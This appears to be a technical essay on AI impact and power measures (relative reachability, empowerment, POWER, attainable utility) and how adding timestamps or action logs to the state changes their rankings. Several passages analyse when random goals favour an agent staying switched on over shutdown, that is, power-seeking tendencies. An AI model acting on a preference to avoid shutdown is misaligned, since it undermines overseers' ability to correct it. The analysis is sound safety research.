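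### Why relative reachability survives a timestamp

In relative reachability, losing the baseline itself is only one term in the sum. The penalty depends more on how many of the baseline's possible futures the agent can still reach. Two agents in different rooms can reach the same states one step later.

Take the inaction baseline (room 1, t), with 10 steps left and no discounting. From the baseline, an agent can reach the baseline itself and three states at each of the 10 later steps, or 31 in total. An agent in (room 2, t) can reach all of these except (room 1, t), so it loses 1. An agent in (off, t) can reach only the 10 later off states among them, so it loses 21. With n steps left, the losses are 1 and 2n + 1:

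| Steps left | Reachable from the baseline | Lost in room 2 | Lost in off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 31 | 1 | 21 |
| 100 | 301 | 1 | 201 |

With 10 steps left, dividing the losses by 31 gives about 0.03 and 0.68. With more time left, these fractions get closer to 0 and 2/3, the scores without timestamps. The measure still separates a reversible move from an irreversible one. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a later variant, the future tasks approach, as equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments, so it should behave the same way here.

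The starting-state baseline also remains informative. In a 10-step episode that begins in room 1, an agent can at first reach 31 timestamped states. After one step, an agent in either room has lost 3 of them, which is unavoidable, while an agent in off has lost 21. This difference may explain why, in the sushi environment, relative reachability still influenced the agent when the unreachability penalty didn't. The moving belt put some states out of reach whatever the agent did, but the agent could keep the states where nobody had eaten the sushi available by taking the dish.

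The timestamped score depends on how much time is left. At the last step, switching off is penalized no more than changing rooms, because there are no later states left to reach. That is reasonable if the world really ends then. But if the time limit is only a convenience of training, a robot that breaks a vase at the last moment gets the same small penalty as one that has moved to the next room. Dividing by the total number of states in the model, as in the formula, doesn't help, because that number is the same at every step.

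If the clock never stops, the total is infinite and the average has no clear meaning. The loss in room 2 is 1 out of infinitely many states, which one could read as zero, but the loss in off is also infinite. Krakovna and colleagues' first version of the measure was a plain sum, without the division. Under that version, the penalty for switching off would be infinite, and no reward could outweigh it. Discounting makes the sum finite. Each of the three states k steps ahead has a reachability of γ^k from the baseline, so the loss is still 1 in room 2 and becomes 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ) in off, which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. The ranking holds, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on a discount factor that someone may have chosen for other reasons. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving states different weights, since people care about some more than others. Weights that shrink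 fast enough with time would also keep the sum finite, but someone would have to choose them.

The two-room world is an easy case because the agent can get anywhere in one step. Suppose instead that the agent is in a corridor where it can step left, step right or wait, and that it is four cells away from the baseline, which is at the end cell. The agent loses 1 timestamped state at the current step, 2 at each of the next two steps, 1 at the step after that and none later. The total stays at 6 however much time is left, whereas the loss from an irreversible move grows with the time left.

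In some worlds, timestamps also make relative reachability fail completely. One example is again an agent that has to shuttle between two cells without ever waiting. Without timestamps, neither cell is a loss compared with the other, because the agent will be in the other one a step later. But if states include timestamps, an agent that is in cell B when the baseline is in cell A can never be in the same cell as the baseline at the same time. It can therefore reach none of the baseline's future states, although it has lost nothing that anyone would care about. So relative reachability works with timestamps only if the agent can catch up with the baseline, for instance by waiting.

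A reader asked Turner how the attainable utility penalty would work in games such as chess, Go and StarCraft, where the agent is always losing access to states. Turner replied that the agent would still try to preserve access to future states as much as possible, relative to doing nothing on that turn. This answer works well for a turn counter, because the loss of earlier positions is the same whether the agent moves or passes and cancels out. A pawn move in chess also rules out positions that would have stayed reachable if the agent had passed, since pawns can't move backwards, and that loss still counts in the comparison. But the answer assumes that the agent can reach some of the same future states whether it moves or passes.

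### Full records leave no shared future

With a full action log, the agent's state and the baseline share no future states once the agent takes an action other than the default. Suppose the baseline is the stepwise one, the agent has three actions to choose from at each step, and 10 steps remain. From the baseline, the agent could produce 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 different logs, counting the baseline's own. All of them contain the default action at the point where the agent did something else. The agent can add entries to its log but can't change old ones, so it can no longer reach any of the 88,573.

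This is true of every action except the default. Going to room 2 loses 88,573 futures, and so does switching off. An agent that is already off loses 88,573 by choosing "go to room 1" instead of the default, even though nothing happens. If we divide the penalty by the number of logs available from the baseline, it is always 0 or 1, like the unreachability penalty with the same log.

A state history does almost the same, except that actions without any effect incur no penalty, because they don't change the history. With 10 steps left, there are 4,083 histories that begin with the baseline's history. An agent whose latest move took it to a different base state can't produce any of them, whether it is now in room 2 or off.

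Relative reachability thus no longer penalizes large damage more than small damage, and it again has what Krakovna called the "what the hell effect" of the plain unreachability penalty. In the example with two vases, an agent with a full log and the inaction baseline loses access to all the baseline's futures when it breaks the first vase, so breaking the second adds no penalty. If the agent had first departed from the default by taking a harmless step to the left, breaking either vase afterward would also add no penalty.

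In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching similar states, which could help if it treated states with different logs as similar. A record that drops its old entries also does much less harm than a full one. Suppose the state contains only the agent's last two actions and no clock. After at least two steps in the two-room world, there are four possible states with the agent in a room, since the last action must match the room and the one before it can be either "go to room 1" or "go to room 2". There are nine states with the agent off, one for each pair of actions. An agent that changes rooms can still reach all 13 states, so it loses nothing, while an agent that switches off loses four of them. The ranking is the same as without a record, but the penalty for switching off falls from 2/3 to 4/13, because the record splits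 the single "off" state into nine that differ only in the agent's last two actions.

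## Counting options and measuring empowerment

An option count depends only on what the agent can reach from its current state and uses no baseline. A timestamp therefore can't make the count constant, as it does the unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline. The timestamp can still change the count, and sometimes the ranking of states, depending on whether the modeller counts states reachable at one step or at any step up to that one.

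### Ten steps from a room and from off

The table gives the option counts for an agent in the two-room world with 10 steps left. The counts start at the first step and exclude the agent's current state, so one entry is 30 where the relative reachability calculation had 31.

| What the state includes | Room, at step 10 | Off, at step 10 | Room, steps 1 to 10 | Off, steps 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
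| Base state only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Timestamp | 3 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| State history | 2,047 | 1 | 4,082 | 10 |
| Action log | 59,049 | 59,049 | 88,572 | 88,572 |

With a timestamp, an agent that starts in a room can be in any of three states at each step, all different from the states at earlier steps, so it can reach 3 × 10 = 30 states over 10 steps. An agent that starts in off can reach only one state per step, or 10 in total. In general, the cumulative count with timestamps is the sum of the exact-step counts, C(s, 1) + C(s, 2) + … + C(s, n). Here the exact-step count is the same at every step, so the timestamp multiplies the agent's options by the number of steps remaining.

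Including the history in the state makes the measure count paths. Over 10 steps, an agent that starts in a room can stay in the rooms throughout, in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, or switch off at step j after j − 1 free choices of room, in 2^(j−1) ways. Summing the second term over j from 1 to 10 gives 1,023, so there are 2,047 histories from a room, compared with one from off. The cumulative count from a room is the sum of 2^(k+1) − 1 over steps k = 1 to 10, which is 4,092 − 10 = 4,082. The room still ranks above off, but its lead at step 10 has grown from 3:1 to 2,047:1 and roughly doubles with each further step, even though the agent can still end up in only the same three places.

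With an action log in the state, the measure counts only the agent's choices. There are three actions at each step, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible logs after 10 steps, and 3 + 9 + … + 59,049 = 88,572 over all 10 steps. The counts are the same starting from off, because the log keeps branching there. The count from off depends on the convention that an agent in off still has three actions. If the modeller gave it only one, its count at step 10 would fall from 59,049 to 1, even though the removed actions had no effect.

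### Two reversals

With timestamps, a live agent with n steps left has a cumulative count of 3n, and a switched-off agent with m steps left has a count of m. So a switched-off agent with 10 steps left scores higher than a live one with 3 steps left, by 10 to 9. A live agent's score also falls from 30 to 27 to 24 as its remaining steps drop from 10 to 9 to 8. Used as a measure of power, the score would show a steady decline even though the agent's choices stayed the same.

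In a task of fixed length this reversal does not affect the agent's next move, since every state it could move to has the same time left, so a room scores 3n and off scores n. The reversal matters if an action can change how long the episode lasts. A helper that maximised another agent's timestamped count could prefer a long episode in which that agent is stuck to a short one in which it can move freely. The switched-off agent's extra time gives it no more options, because its 10 points are for states that will come about whatever it does. Taking the logarithm of each step's count before adding them up would remove these points, because log₂ 1 = 0. Another remedy is to look the same number of steps ahead from every state, with a clock that runs on past the end of the window.

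If the state includes a history of past states, the live agent with 3 steps left can reach 3 + 7 + 15 = 25 states, still more than the 10 the switched-off agent can reach. If the state includes a log of actions instead, the live agent can reach 39 states and the switched-off agent can reach 88,572.

The second reversal involves two agents. One is in a one-way corridor, where every action moves it to the next cell. The other can move freely between two rooms and has no off switch. Over 10 steps, the first agent can reach 10 new cells, while the second can reach only 2 rooms. With timestamps, the corridor still has 10 reachable states, because the agent can be in each cell at only one time, but the rooms now have 2 × 10 = 20.

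Here the timestamped ranking is the better one. The agent in the corridor has no choice about where it will be at any step, but the count of distinct states still goes up with every new cell it passes through. With timestamps, it gets the same score as an agent that is switched off. This result depends on the agent being unable to wait. If it could wait, it could be in any of k + 1 cells at step k, including the one it started from. Its timestamped count would then be 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65, and the corridor would rank higher under both counts.

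### Counting without a time limit

If the clock never stops, every cumulative count of augmented states is infinite, even from the off state, so the counts no longer rank the states. The exact-step counts with a timestamp are still 3 and 1, however far ahead one looks.

Discounting helps in some cases. In a deterministic world, summing Krakovna and colleagues' discounted reachability over all states except the current one gives an option count in which distant states weigh less. With timestamps, this count is 3γ/(1 − γ) for a room and γ/(1 − γ) for off, or 27 and 9 at γ = 0.9. With records that branch, the number of states can grow too fast for discounting to keep the sum finite. The sum is infinite over state histories from a room if γ is at least 1/2, and over action logs from every state if γ is at least 1/3. Discount factors used in practice are usually far above both thresholds.

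### What each record does to empowerment

Empowerment, the most information that the next n actions can carry about the state n steps later, uses only the state at the end. In the two-room world with n = 10, it comes to the following:

| What the state includes | Room | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Base state only | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| Timestamp | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| State history | 11.0 bits | 0 bits |
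| Action log | 15.85 bits | 15.85 bits |

The timestamp changes nothing because it carries no information about the actions. Let T be the reading of the clock at the end. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(A; Sₙ, T) = I(A; Sₙ) + I(A; T | Sₙ).

An agent that starts at step t always finishes at step t + n, so T is a constant and the last term is zero. This holds for every distribution over action sequences, so it also holds for the maximum.

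The argument requires a fixed horizon. If the final reading comes at a random time, a clock can add information even though the agent cannot influence the clock. For example, suppose an agent chooses which of two cells to enter and must then move back and forth between them. If the reading is equally likely to come at an odd or an even step, the agent's position alone gives no information about its choice, but position and time together provide 1 bit of information, which is enough to identify the choice. A clock can also carry information if some actions take longer than others or end the episode early.

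Adding a history to the state raises the empowerment of a room to log₂ 2,047, just under 11 bits, and each further step adds about one more bit. The empowerment of off stays at log₂ 1 = 0. To use the channel fully, the agent would have to make all 2,047 histories equally likely, so it would switch off at the first step with a probability of 1 in 2,047. If the agent could only care about which of the three base states it ends up in, 1.585 bits would be enough to pick one, and the other 9.4 bits would only distinguish between routes.

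*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* measures information about whole trajectories and gives an example in which useless controls score highest. A robot can either give a person control of seven switches that are irrelevant to their goals or let them reach any of four goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each of three steps, which makes 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach.

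Recording the route causes only part of the problem here. If we count only final states, the switches can end in 64 arrangements (those with at most three flipped), or 6 bits, while the goals allow five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. The switches score higher either way, and counting trajectories widens the gap from 3.7 bits to 5.3. The same paper also gives a reason to keep the history. "Eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room" are goals about the route, and we can express them as sets of states only if the state records how the agent got there.

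Empowerment and option counts can differ when the environment is random. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms the agent enters at each step, whatever the agent does. After 10 steps there are 1,024 possible state histories, and an option count would include them all. Empowerment is 0 bits with or without the history, because the agent's actions have no effect on which rooms it enters.

An action log removes even this protection. The final state now includes the sequence A itself, so nothing about A remains uncertain once the state is known:

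I(A; Sₙ, A) = H(A) − H(A | Sₙ, A) = H(A).

The entropy H(A) is largest when every sequence is equally likely, where it equals n · log₂ |𝒜|, with |𝒜| the number of actions. For three actions and 10 steps, this is 15.85 bits. The formula doesn't include the transition probabilities, so the result is the same in a room, in the off state and in the world run by coin tosses. A switched-off agent, whose empowerment would otherwise be zero, therefore gets the highest possible score.

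In their survey, Salge and colleagues wrote that if an agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would lead to a different sensor state, and empowerment would be the same in every state. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment would then have no reason to prefer one state to another. They found that empowerment is also uniform in a maze of 100 cells with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can get from any cell to any other within 100 steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere. They named the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so knowing and powerful that they had to act through limited human fighters for anything to matter.

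### What the sensor has to leave out

The original definition of empowerment measures information at a sensor, so a model can contain the log without the measurement including it. If nobody chooses a sensor, though, the log is likely to be included. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, setting the sensor matrix to the identity makes the sensor report the full state, which would include any record stored there. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, given a horizon and a convention about resolution. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how empowered an agent is before specifying the sensor.

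The sensor only needs to leave out entries that the agent makes during the n steps and that would be the same whether or not its actions worked. This includes anything logged in the off state. The sensor can keep entries made before the n steps began, because they are the same whatever the agent does next and so add no information. It can also keep a clock if the horizon is fixed. The position of a box that the agent has pushed can stay too, since it reveals something about the agent's past actions only if the push succeeded.

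If the state includes a log of the last two actions, 13 final states are possible from a room and 9 from off, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 and 3.17 bits respectively. The room still ranks higher, but even this short log shrinks its lead from 1.585 bits to 0.53.

Choosing sensors to maximise empowerment would not lead a designer away from action logs. Salge and colleagues used simulated evolution to place an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. Those sensors could detect only the concentration of a marker substance. If an action log had been available for little penalty, it would have been hard to beat, since it would convey n · log₂ |𝒜| bits about n actions, the most any sensor can.

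### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

These questions have become practical with language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text. The raw data is a transcript, which includes a log of the agent's actions unless someone removes them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposed a method, EELMA, that estimates empowerment from such transcripts without using the agents' goals or rewards.

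Their quantity differs from the classical one in two ways. It measures how much information a single action gives about a later state, at a random delay that is usually short. It also uses the actions the agent tends to choose, which makes it effective rather than potential empowerment.

Song and colleagues define empowerment over the environment's underlying state, which the text only describes. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" should count as the same state, but a method that counts distinct strings would treat them as two. EELMA passes each observation through a pretrained text encoder and compresses the result to 32 numbers. It then learns to distinguish the observation that came later from observations in other transcripts, once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information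 the action provides about the later observation.

They checked the method on text versions of two puzzles for which they could calculate the true values, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When another language model had reworded the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. In another comparison, however, the average estimate on reworded Tower of Hanoi transcripts was 0.025 bits, far below the true average of 0.295. The encoder evidently doesn't always match two descriptions of the same state.

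They also tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on mock websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This is weak evidence because there were only four models, and the correlation across all 16 combinations of model and domain was 0.39. In a variant where the agent had to find a password and log in, the estimate averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative even though true mutual information can't.) Logging in gives the agent access to more of the site, so a measure of options ought to detect it.

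In the login task, GPT-4o without memory failed all 20 attempts to log in, but with a memory of one previous step it succeeded on 137 of 182. In Song and colleagues' formalism, the memory is part of the agent's policy, not the environment state. The agent can therefore use what it remembers to act more effectively, but a longer memory alone does not raise the measure.

Records can still enter through the text of the observations. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, with the largest scoring highest. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented various invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted these differences as influence. The off state with an action log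 has the same defect, since the log shows what the agent tried even though the attempt accomplished nothing.

In the two puzzles, every observation starts with the step number, and in WebArena, each observation includes a line giving the previous action. Song and colleagues don't say whether they removed these before running the estimator. The step number probably matters little, because apart from revealing the random delay, it helps the estimator equally with and without the action. The previous-action line could matter more. It reveals the measured action whenever the later observation is the very next one, which at γ = 0.9 would be 9 per cent of the time. If the agent's next action had an entropy of 3 bits, for example, the line could add as much as 0.27 bits to the true quantity. For comparison, the average estimates for the three OpenAI models in WebArena lie between 0.36 and 0.71 bits.

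Including a full transcript in every observation would be much worse, because any later observation would reveal the action. The measure would then depend only on how unpredictable the agent's next action was, so an agent that typed at random would score higher than a competent one.

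## Average value over random goals

Option counts and empowerment treat every distinguishable state as a separate outcome. POWER measures how well an agent could do on average over goals drawn at random, and optimality probability is the share of those goals for which an action is best. A record in the state affects POWER and optimality probability because it allows more goals. With a timestamp, for example, a random goal can give room 2 a high reward at step 5 and a low one at step 6.

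If each augmented state gets the reward drawn for its base state, adding the record changes neither measure, because optimal values don't depend on the record. The calculations below instead use a separate reward for each augmented state, drawn IID from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

### One dead end against three

In one example world, an agent always has two actions, "down" and "right". From the start, down leads to a dead end (an absorbing state). Right leads to a fork, where down leads to another dead end and right leads to a last fork with a dead end either way. The agent can therefore reach any of three dead ends if it first goes right, but only one if it first goes down.

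At a discount factor near 1, the few steps before a dead end hardly affect the agent's average reward, which is approximately the reward of the dead end where it settles. The highest of k independent uniform draws from [0, 1] averages k/(k + 1). The agent can reach four dead ends from the start, so POWER there is 4/5. It is 3/4 at the first fork, 2/3 at the last fork and 1/2 at a dead end. Each of the four dead ends is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are to the right, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of goals.

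These figures depend on the agent caring about the distant future. At a discount factor near 0, only the next state counts, and half of all goals favour each action. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019) works through a smaller version, in which the agent can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. As the discount factor rises from 0 to 1, the share of goals that favour waiting rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

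When the state includes a timestamp, an agent in a dead end receives a new random reward at every step, and with γ near 1 its score averages many of them. By the law of large numbers, that average is close to 1/2 in all four dead ends, so choosing the best one gains little, and POWER tends to 1/2 in every state. The discounted average has a variance of (1/12) · (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so its standard deviation is about 0.020 at γ = 0.99. The best of four such averages lies about one standard deviation above the mean, which gives the start a POWER of about 0.52. At γ = 0.999 it is about 0.507.

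The 3/4 share remains when timestamps are added, because one of the four averages is still the highest and, as γ approaches 1, each is equally likely to be. Optimality probability ignores how much better the best action is. Compared with choosing freely, an agent that had to go down would lose an average of 0.30 per step without timestamps, and 0.02 with timestamps and γ = 0.99. More generally, Turner and colleagues say that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while optimality probability depends on something like its median.

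A state history has the same effect as a timestamp here, because there is only one route to each place. An action log has a different effect if it keeps growing in the dead ends, because the agent can still press "down" or "right" there, and each choice leads to a new log with its own reward. Every state then has two successors, each of those has two more, and so on without end, so every state has the same POWER. By the same symmetry, half of all goals favour each action at the start.

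The common value of POWER is 2/3 when γ is near 0 and rises to about 0.82 as γ approaches 1. It rises because a log has 2^k possible continuations after k steps, and the best of so many contains a run of unusually high rewards. The limit is the threshold v above which 2^k times the probability that k uniform draws average at least v no longer grows exponentially with k. A dead end therefore has slightly more POWER than the start had in the base model.

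If logging stops when the agent reaches a dead end, each dead end is again a single state with a single reward. The graph is then the same as without a log, so the original figures apply.

| What the state includes | POWER of the start | POWER of a dead end | Goals that favour going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base state only | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Timestamp or state history | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Action log that keeps growing | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1/2 |
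| Action log that stops at a dead end | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

All entries are limits as γ approaches 1.

Many goals would fall between the extremes of caring only about the place and caring about each moment separately. Suppose the reward is w times a fixed random reward for the place plus 1 − w times a random reward for the place at that step. The second part averages out to 1/2, so the POWER of the start tends to 1/2 + 0.3w, while the share that favours going right stays at 3/4. One therefore needs some view about likely goals before attaching meaning to the size of POWER. An early version of Turner and colleagues' paper offered one way to think about this. An agent receives tasks from a known distribution, with a pause between them in which it can move to any state. During the pause it should wait where its average optimal value is highest. On that reading, the right w depends on how many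 of the tasks specify a time. (Taken literally, the story fails once the state includes a clock, since the agent can't go back to an earlier time during the pause.)

### When the agent can choose again at every step

POWER falls sharply in the branching world because the agent makes its last effective choice early and cannot influence its rewards after that. In the two-room world, an agent that stays switched on can choose again at every step.

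Without a record, an agent in either room can go straight to the best of three states and stay there, so its POWER is 3/4 at every discount factor. With timestamps, it can enter whichever room has the higher reward at each step, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. An agent that has switched off has no choice, so its reward averages 1/2 in both cases. Timestamps therefore reduce the advantage of being in a room over being off from 1/4 to 1/6.

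Timestamps have a larger effect on the share of goals that favour switching off at once. Without timestamps, the share is 1/3, because off is as likely as either of the two rooms to be the best place. With timestamps, suppose first that only two steps remain and there is no discounting. An agent that goes to a room at the first step can still switch off at the second. Immediate shutdown is therefore optimal only if off's reward at the first step exceeds the better room's by at least as much as the agent would gain at the second step from a free choice instead of staying off. This holds for 17/90 of goals, or 19 per cent.

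Over 100 steps, an agent that always picks the better room collects on average about 16.7 more reward than one that is off, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. By the normal approximation, shutting down at the first step is the better choice for fewer than one goal in 100,000. The same happens with an endless clock as γ approaches 1. So a timestamp can lower the POWER of a live agent while making shutdown the better choice for far fewer random goals.

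| What the state includes | POWER of a room | POWER of off | Goals that favour switching off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base state only | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Timestamp | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| State history | 0.82 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Action log | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1/3 |

These values are again limits as γ approaches 1. With a state history, a live agent can choose between two new rooms at every step, and their futures don't overlap, so its POWER rises to 0.82, as in a tree with two branches. With an action log, every state has three branches, including off, so POWER is 0.88 everywhere. The share for shutdown is then 1/3 because "switch off" is one of three interchangeable log entries. The share is also 1/3 in the base model, but for a different reason, so you can't tell from the share alone whether adding a log has removed the difference between live and off states.

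A short record distorts POWER much less. Turner (2020), in *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, notes that the theory can handle environments that depend on several past steps by converting them into equivalent ordinary MDPs, which in practice means storing the recent past in the state. Suppose each state in the two-room world also records the previous base state, but nothing earlier. As γ approaches 1, the useful long-run plans are to stay in room 1, stay in room 2, alternate between them, or be off. Alternating earns the average of two random rewards, and each of the other plans earns a single random reward. The POWER of a room rises from 0.75 to 0.78, and the share of goals for which it is optimal to end up in off falls from 33 to 27 per cent.

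### What happens when the clock stops

The limits above assume that the clock runs for much longer than the agent's effective planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only finite MDPs, so the clock has to stop at some step for them to apply. One convention is to freeze the final augmented state and let the agent collect that state's reward forever.

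Under that convention, if γ approaches 1 while the length of the clock stays fixed, the frozen state dominates everything before it. POWER then tends to k/(k + 1), where k is the number of augmented states the agent could be in when the clock stops. This k is the exact-step option count from the previous section. In the branching world with a timestamp, four final states are available from the start, so its POWER is back at 4/5. After 10 steps in the two-room world:

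| What the state includes | POWER of a room | POWER of off |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| State history | 2,047/2,048 | 1/2 |
| Action log | 59,049/59,050 | 59,049/59,050 |

A timestamp can therefore preserve the differences in POWER between states if the agent's horizon is longer than the clock, or remove them if it is shorter. The start of the branching world has a POWER of about 0.52 when γ = 0.99 and the clock runs for thousands of steps, and about 0.80 when γ = 0.9999 and the clock stops after 10 steps. An action log removes the differences in either case.

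### What the symmetry theorems establish

Early versions of Turner and colleagues' paper assumed IID rewards, but the later version uses an argument about permutations instead, and its results don't depend on rewards being uniform. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its values among the states. In the paper's sense, a tendency holds for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour one action as favour the other. The theorems extend this to orbits of distributions of rewards.

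The main condition is that swapping certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after action a′ into one available after action a. A visit distribution lists the discounted visits a policy would make to each state. Under this condition, swapping the rewards of those pairs turns any reward function that favours a′ into one in the same orbit that favours a, so at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour a as favour a′. The result about POWER also requires that the agent can't return to the current state after taking a′. The result about optimality probability also requires that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking one of the two actions, or an equivalent one, in the current state.

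In the base version of the branching world, this condition fails. Going down puts the agent in one state for good, whereas going right always takes it through a fork first, so no relabelling turns the visit distribution for going down into any of those for going right. Turner and colleagues have separate results for this case, but they hold at γ = 1, where only the agent's long-run average reward counts. Those results compare the cycles in which the agent can end up, so going right, which can lead to three dead ends, ranks above going down, which leads to one.

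Adding a timestamp to the state restores the symmetry. Every path then visits one new state per step, so going down and going right to the nearest dead end have visit distributions of the same shape. The stronger theorem therefore applies at every discount factor, and going right is optimal for most goals in each orbit. Timestamps also remove a known type of counterexample. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an environment where, for a particular discount factor and a reward distribution skewed towards high values, the action that leaves the agent with no further choices is optimal more often. An agent that stays put receives a single random reward repeatedly, while one that moves on receives a mixture of several, which is less likely to be extreme. With timestamps, both receive mixtures with the same weights, so staying put no longer has this advantage.

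When the state includes a growing action log and the world is deterministic, the futures after action a and the futures after action a′ contain copies of each other. Swapping the logs that begin with a with those that begin with a′ turns every reward function that favours one action into one that favours the other. Every orbit therefore contains as many reward functions that favour a as favour a′, at every discount factor.

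The same counting works for goals that aren't sums of rewards. A utility function on histories assigns one number to each complete history, which is equivalent to a reward given only in the final state of a history-augmented model. Over 10 steps from room 1, one state history begins with switching off and 1,023 begin with going to room 2. If the values of any utility function are shuffled among all the histories, the highest value among these 1,024 is equally likely to land on any of them, so at least 1,023 in every 1,024 shuffled functions prefer going to room 2 or are indifferent. If the histories include actions, there are 59,049 of them, and 19,683 begin with each of the three actions. Exactly as many shuffled functions then strictly prefer switching off to going to room 2 as the reverse. In a deterministic world, recording the states alongside the actions doesn't change these counts.

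These results also apply to preferences. Under the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent with coherent preferences over gambles acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and permuting the outcomes in its preferences permutes the utility function in the same way. So if we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over state histories, we have some evidence that it would rather stay switched on, but if those histories also include its actions, we have no evidence about its first move.

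Both conclusions are about counts within an orbit. They don't imply that an agent with a logged history will act at random, since a goal about base states still has the same best actions. The counts also don't measure how likely anyone is to build an agent with each goal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They found similar tendencies in many decision-making procedures, provided the procedures are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter such as the goal can change the choice.

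An action log makes POWER constant across states only if the pattern of randomness is the same everywhere, for example if there is none. Suppose γ is near 0 and an agent has two actions. If each action leads to one known state, the agent's POWER is the average of the better of two uniform draws, 2/3. If each action instead leads to one of two states with equal probability, the agent chooses between two averages of two draws, and its POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62. POWER differs even though the log branches two ways at every step in both cases. Empowerment with a log stays constant even if the pattern of randomness varies between states.

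In the comments on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth criticized the framework more generally, arguing that an MDP without further structure treats the whole world as one object, so an action that changes anything changes the entire state. He proposed models with separate variables, in which only a few nearby variables influence what happens far away. Turner agreed with the criticism. IID rewards over timestamped states are an extreme instance of the problem, since a state that differs only in its timestamp gets an independently drawn reward, just as a state in which the agent has been switched off does.

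### Attainable utility with random goals

Attainable utility preservation is the use of the attainable utility measure as a penalty for side effects. If V_i is the optimal value for the i-th of k auxiliary goals, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/k) · Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|,

where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. With many goals drawn at random, this approaches the average absolute difference in optimal value. It is related to POWER but is not a difference in POWER, because gains for some goals don't cancel losses for others.

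Take the two-room world at γ = 0.99, with room 1 at the current time as the baseline:

| What the state includes | Penalty in room 2 | Penalty in off |
|---|---|---|
| Base state only | 0.33 | 25 |
| Timestamp | 0.33 | 16.5 |
| State history | below 1 | at least 16.5 |
| Action log | the same constant, below 1 | the same constant, below 1 |

In the first two rows, the rooms offer the same future, so changing rooms affects only the current reward, and two uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average. The penalty for switching off is about a quarter of a point per step in the base model and a sixth with timestamps, and it adds up over the agent's horizon. Timestamps therefore reduce the penalty by a third, but it still distinguishes an irreversible move from a reversible one.

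With a state history, attainable utility also preserves the ranking better than relative reachability, which counts a change of rooms as a total loss. After changing rooms, the agent can still produce as many histories as before, and the best of them is worth about as much for a random goal. An agent that has switched off has only one history left. Averaging over random goals therefore makes the penalty depend mainly on how much choice remains, and much less on whether the agent can still reach the same augmented states.

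With an action log, every departure from the default leads to a tree of the same shape as the baseline's, with independent rewards. The POWER of the two states is identical. The penalty is not zero, however, since each particular goal is worth a little more on one side or the other. In a deterministic world with two actions, the expected penalty can be worked out from the recursion V = r + γ · max(V₁, V₂), where r is the current reward and V₁ and V₂ are independent values with the same distribution as V. Let D be their average absolute difference. The larger of the two exceeds their common mean by D/2 on average. Substituting this into the definition of POWER gives

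D = 2 · POWER − 1.

D is 1/3 when γ is near 0 and approaches 0.63 as γ approaches 1. Every action except the default incurs this penalty, even when the agent is in a dead end and the action has no effect. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be half as large but just as uninformative.

In the branching world, adding a record to the state can greatly shrink the penalty. Suppose the default action is to go right, the agent goes down, and γ = 0.99. The penalty is about 35 in the base model, about 2.5 with timestamps, and between 1/3 and 0.63 with a growing log. If a designer tuned the weight β on the base model and then added timestamps, the penalty would be about 14 times weaker.

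With random goals over places, attainable utility penalises swapping one irreversible outcome for another almost as heavily as losing options. This weakness does not come from the record. In the base model, an agent that chooses one of the last two dead ends when the default is the other incurs a penalty of about 33, although both leave it with no choices. The penalty for giving up three dead ends for one is 35.

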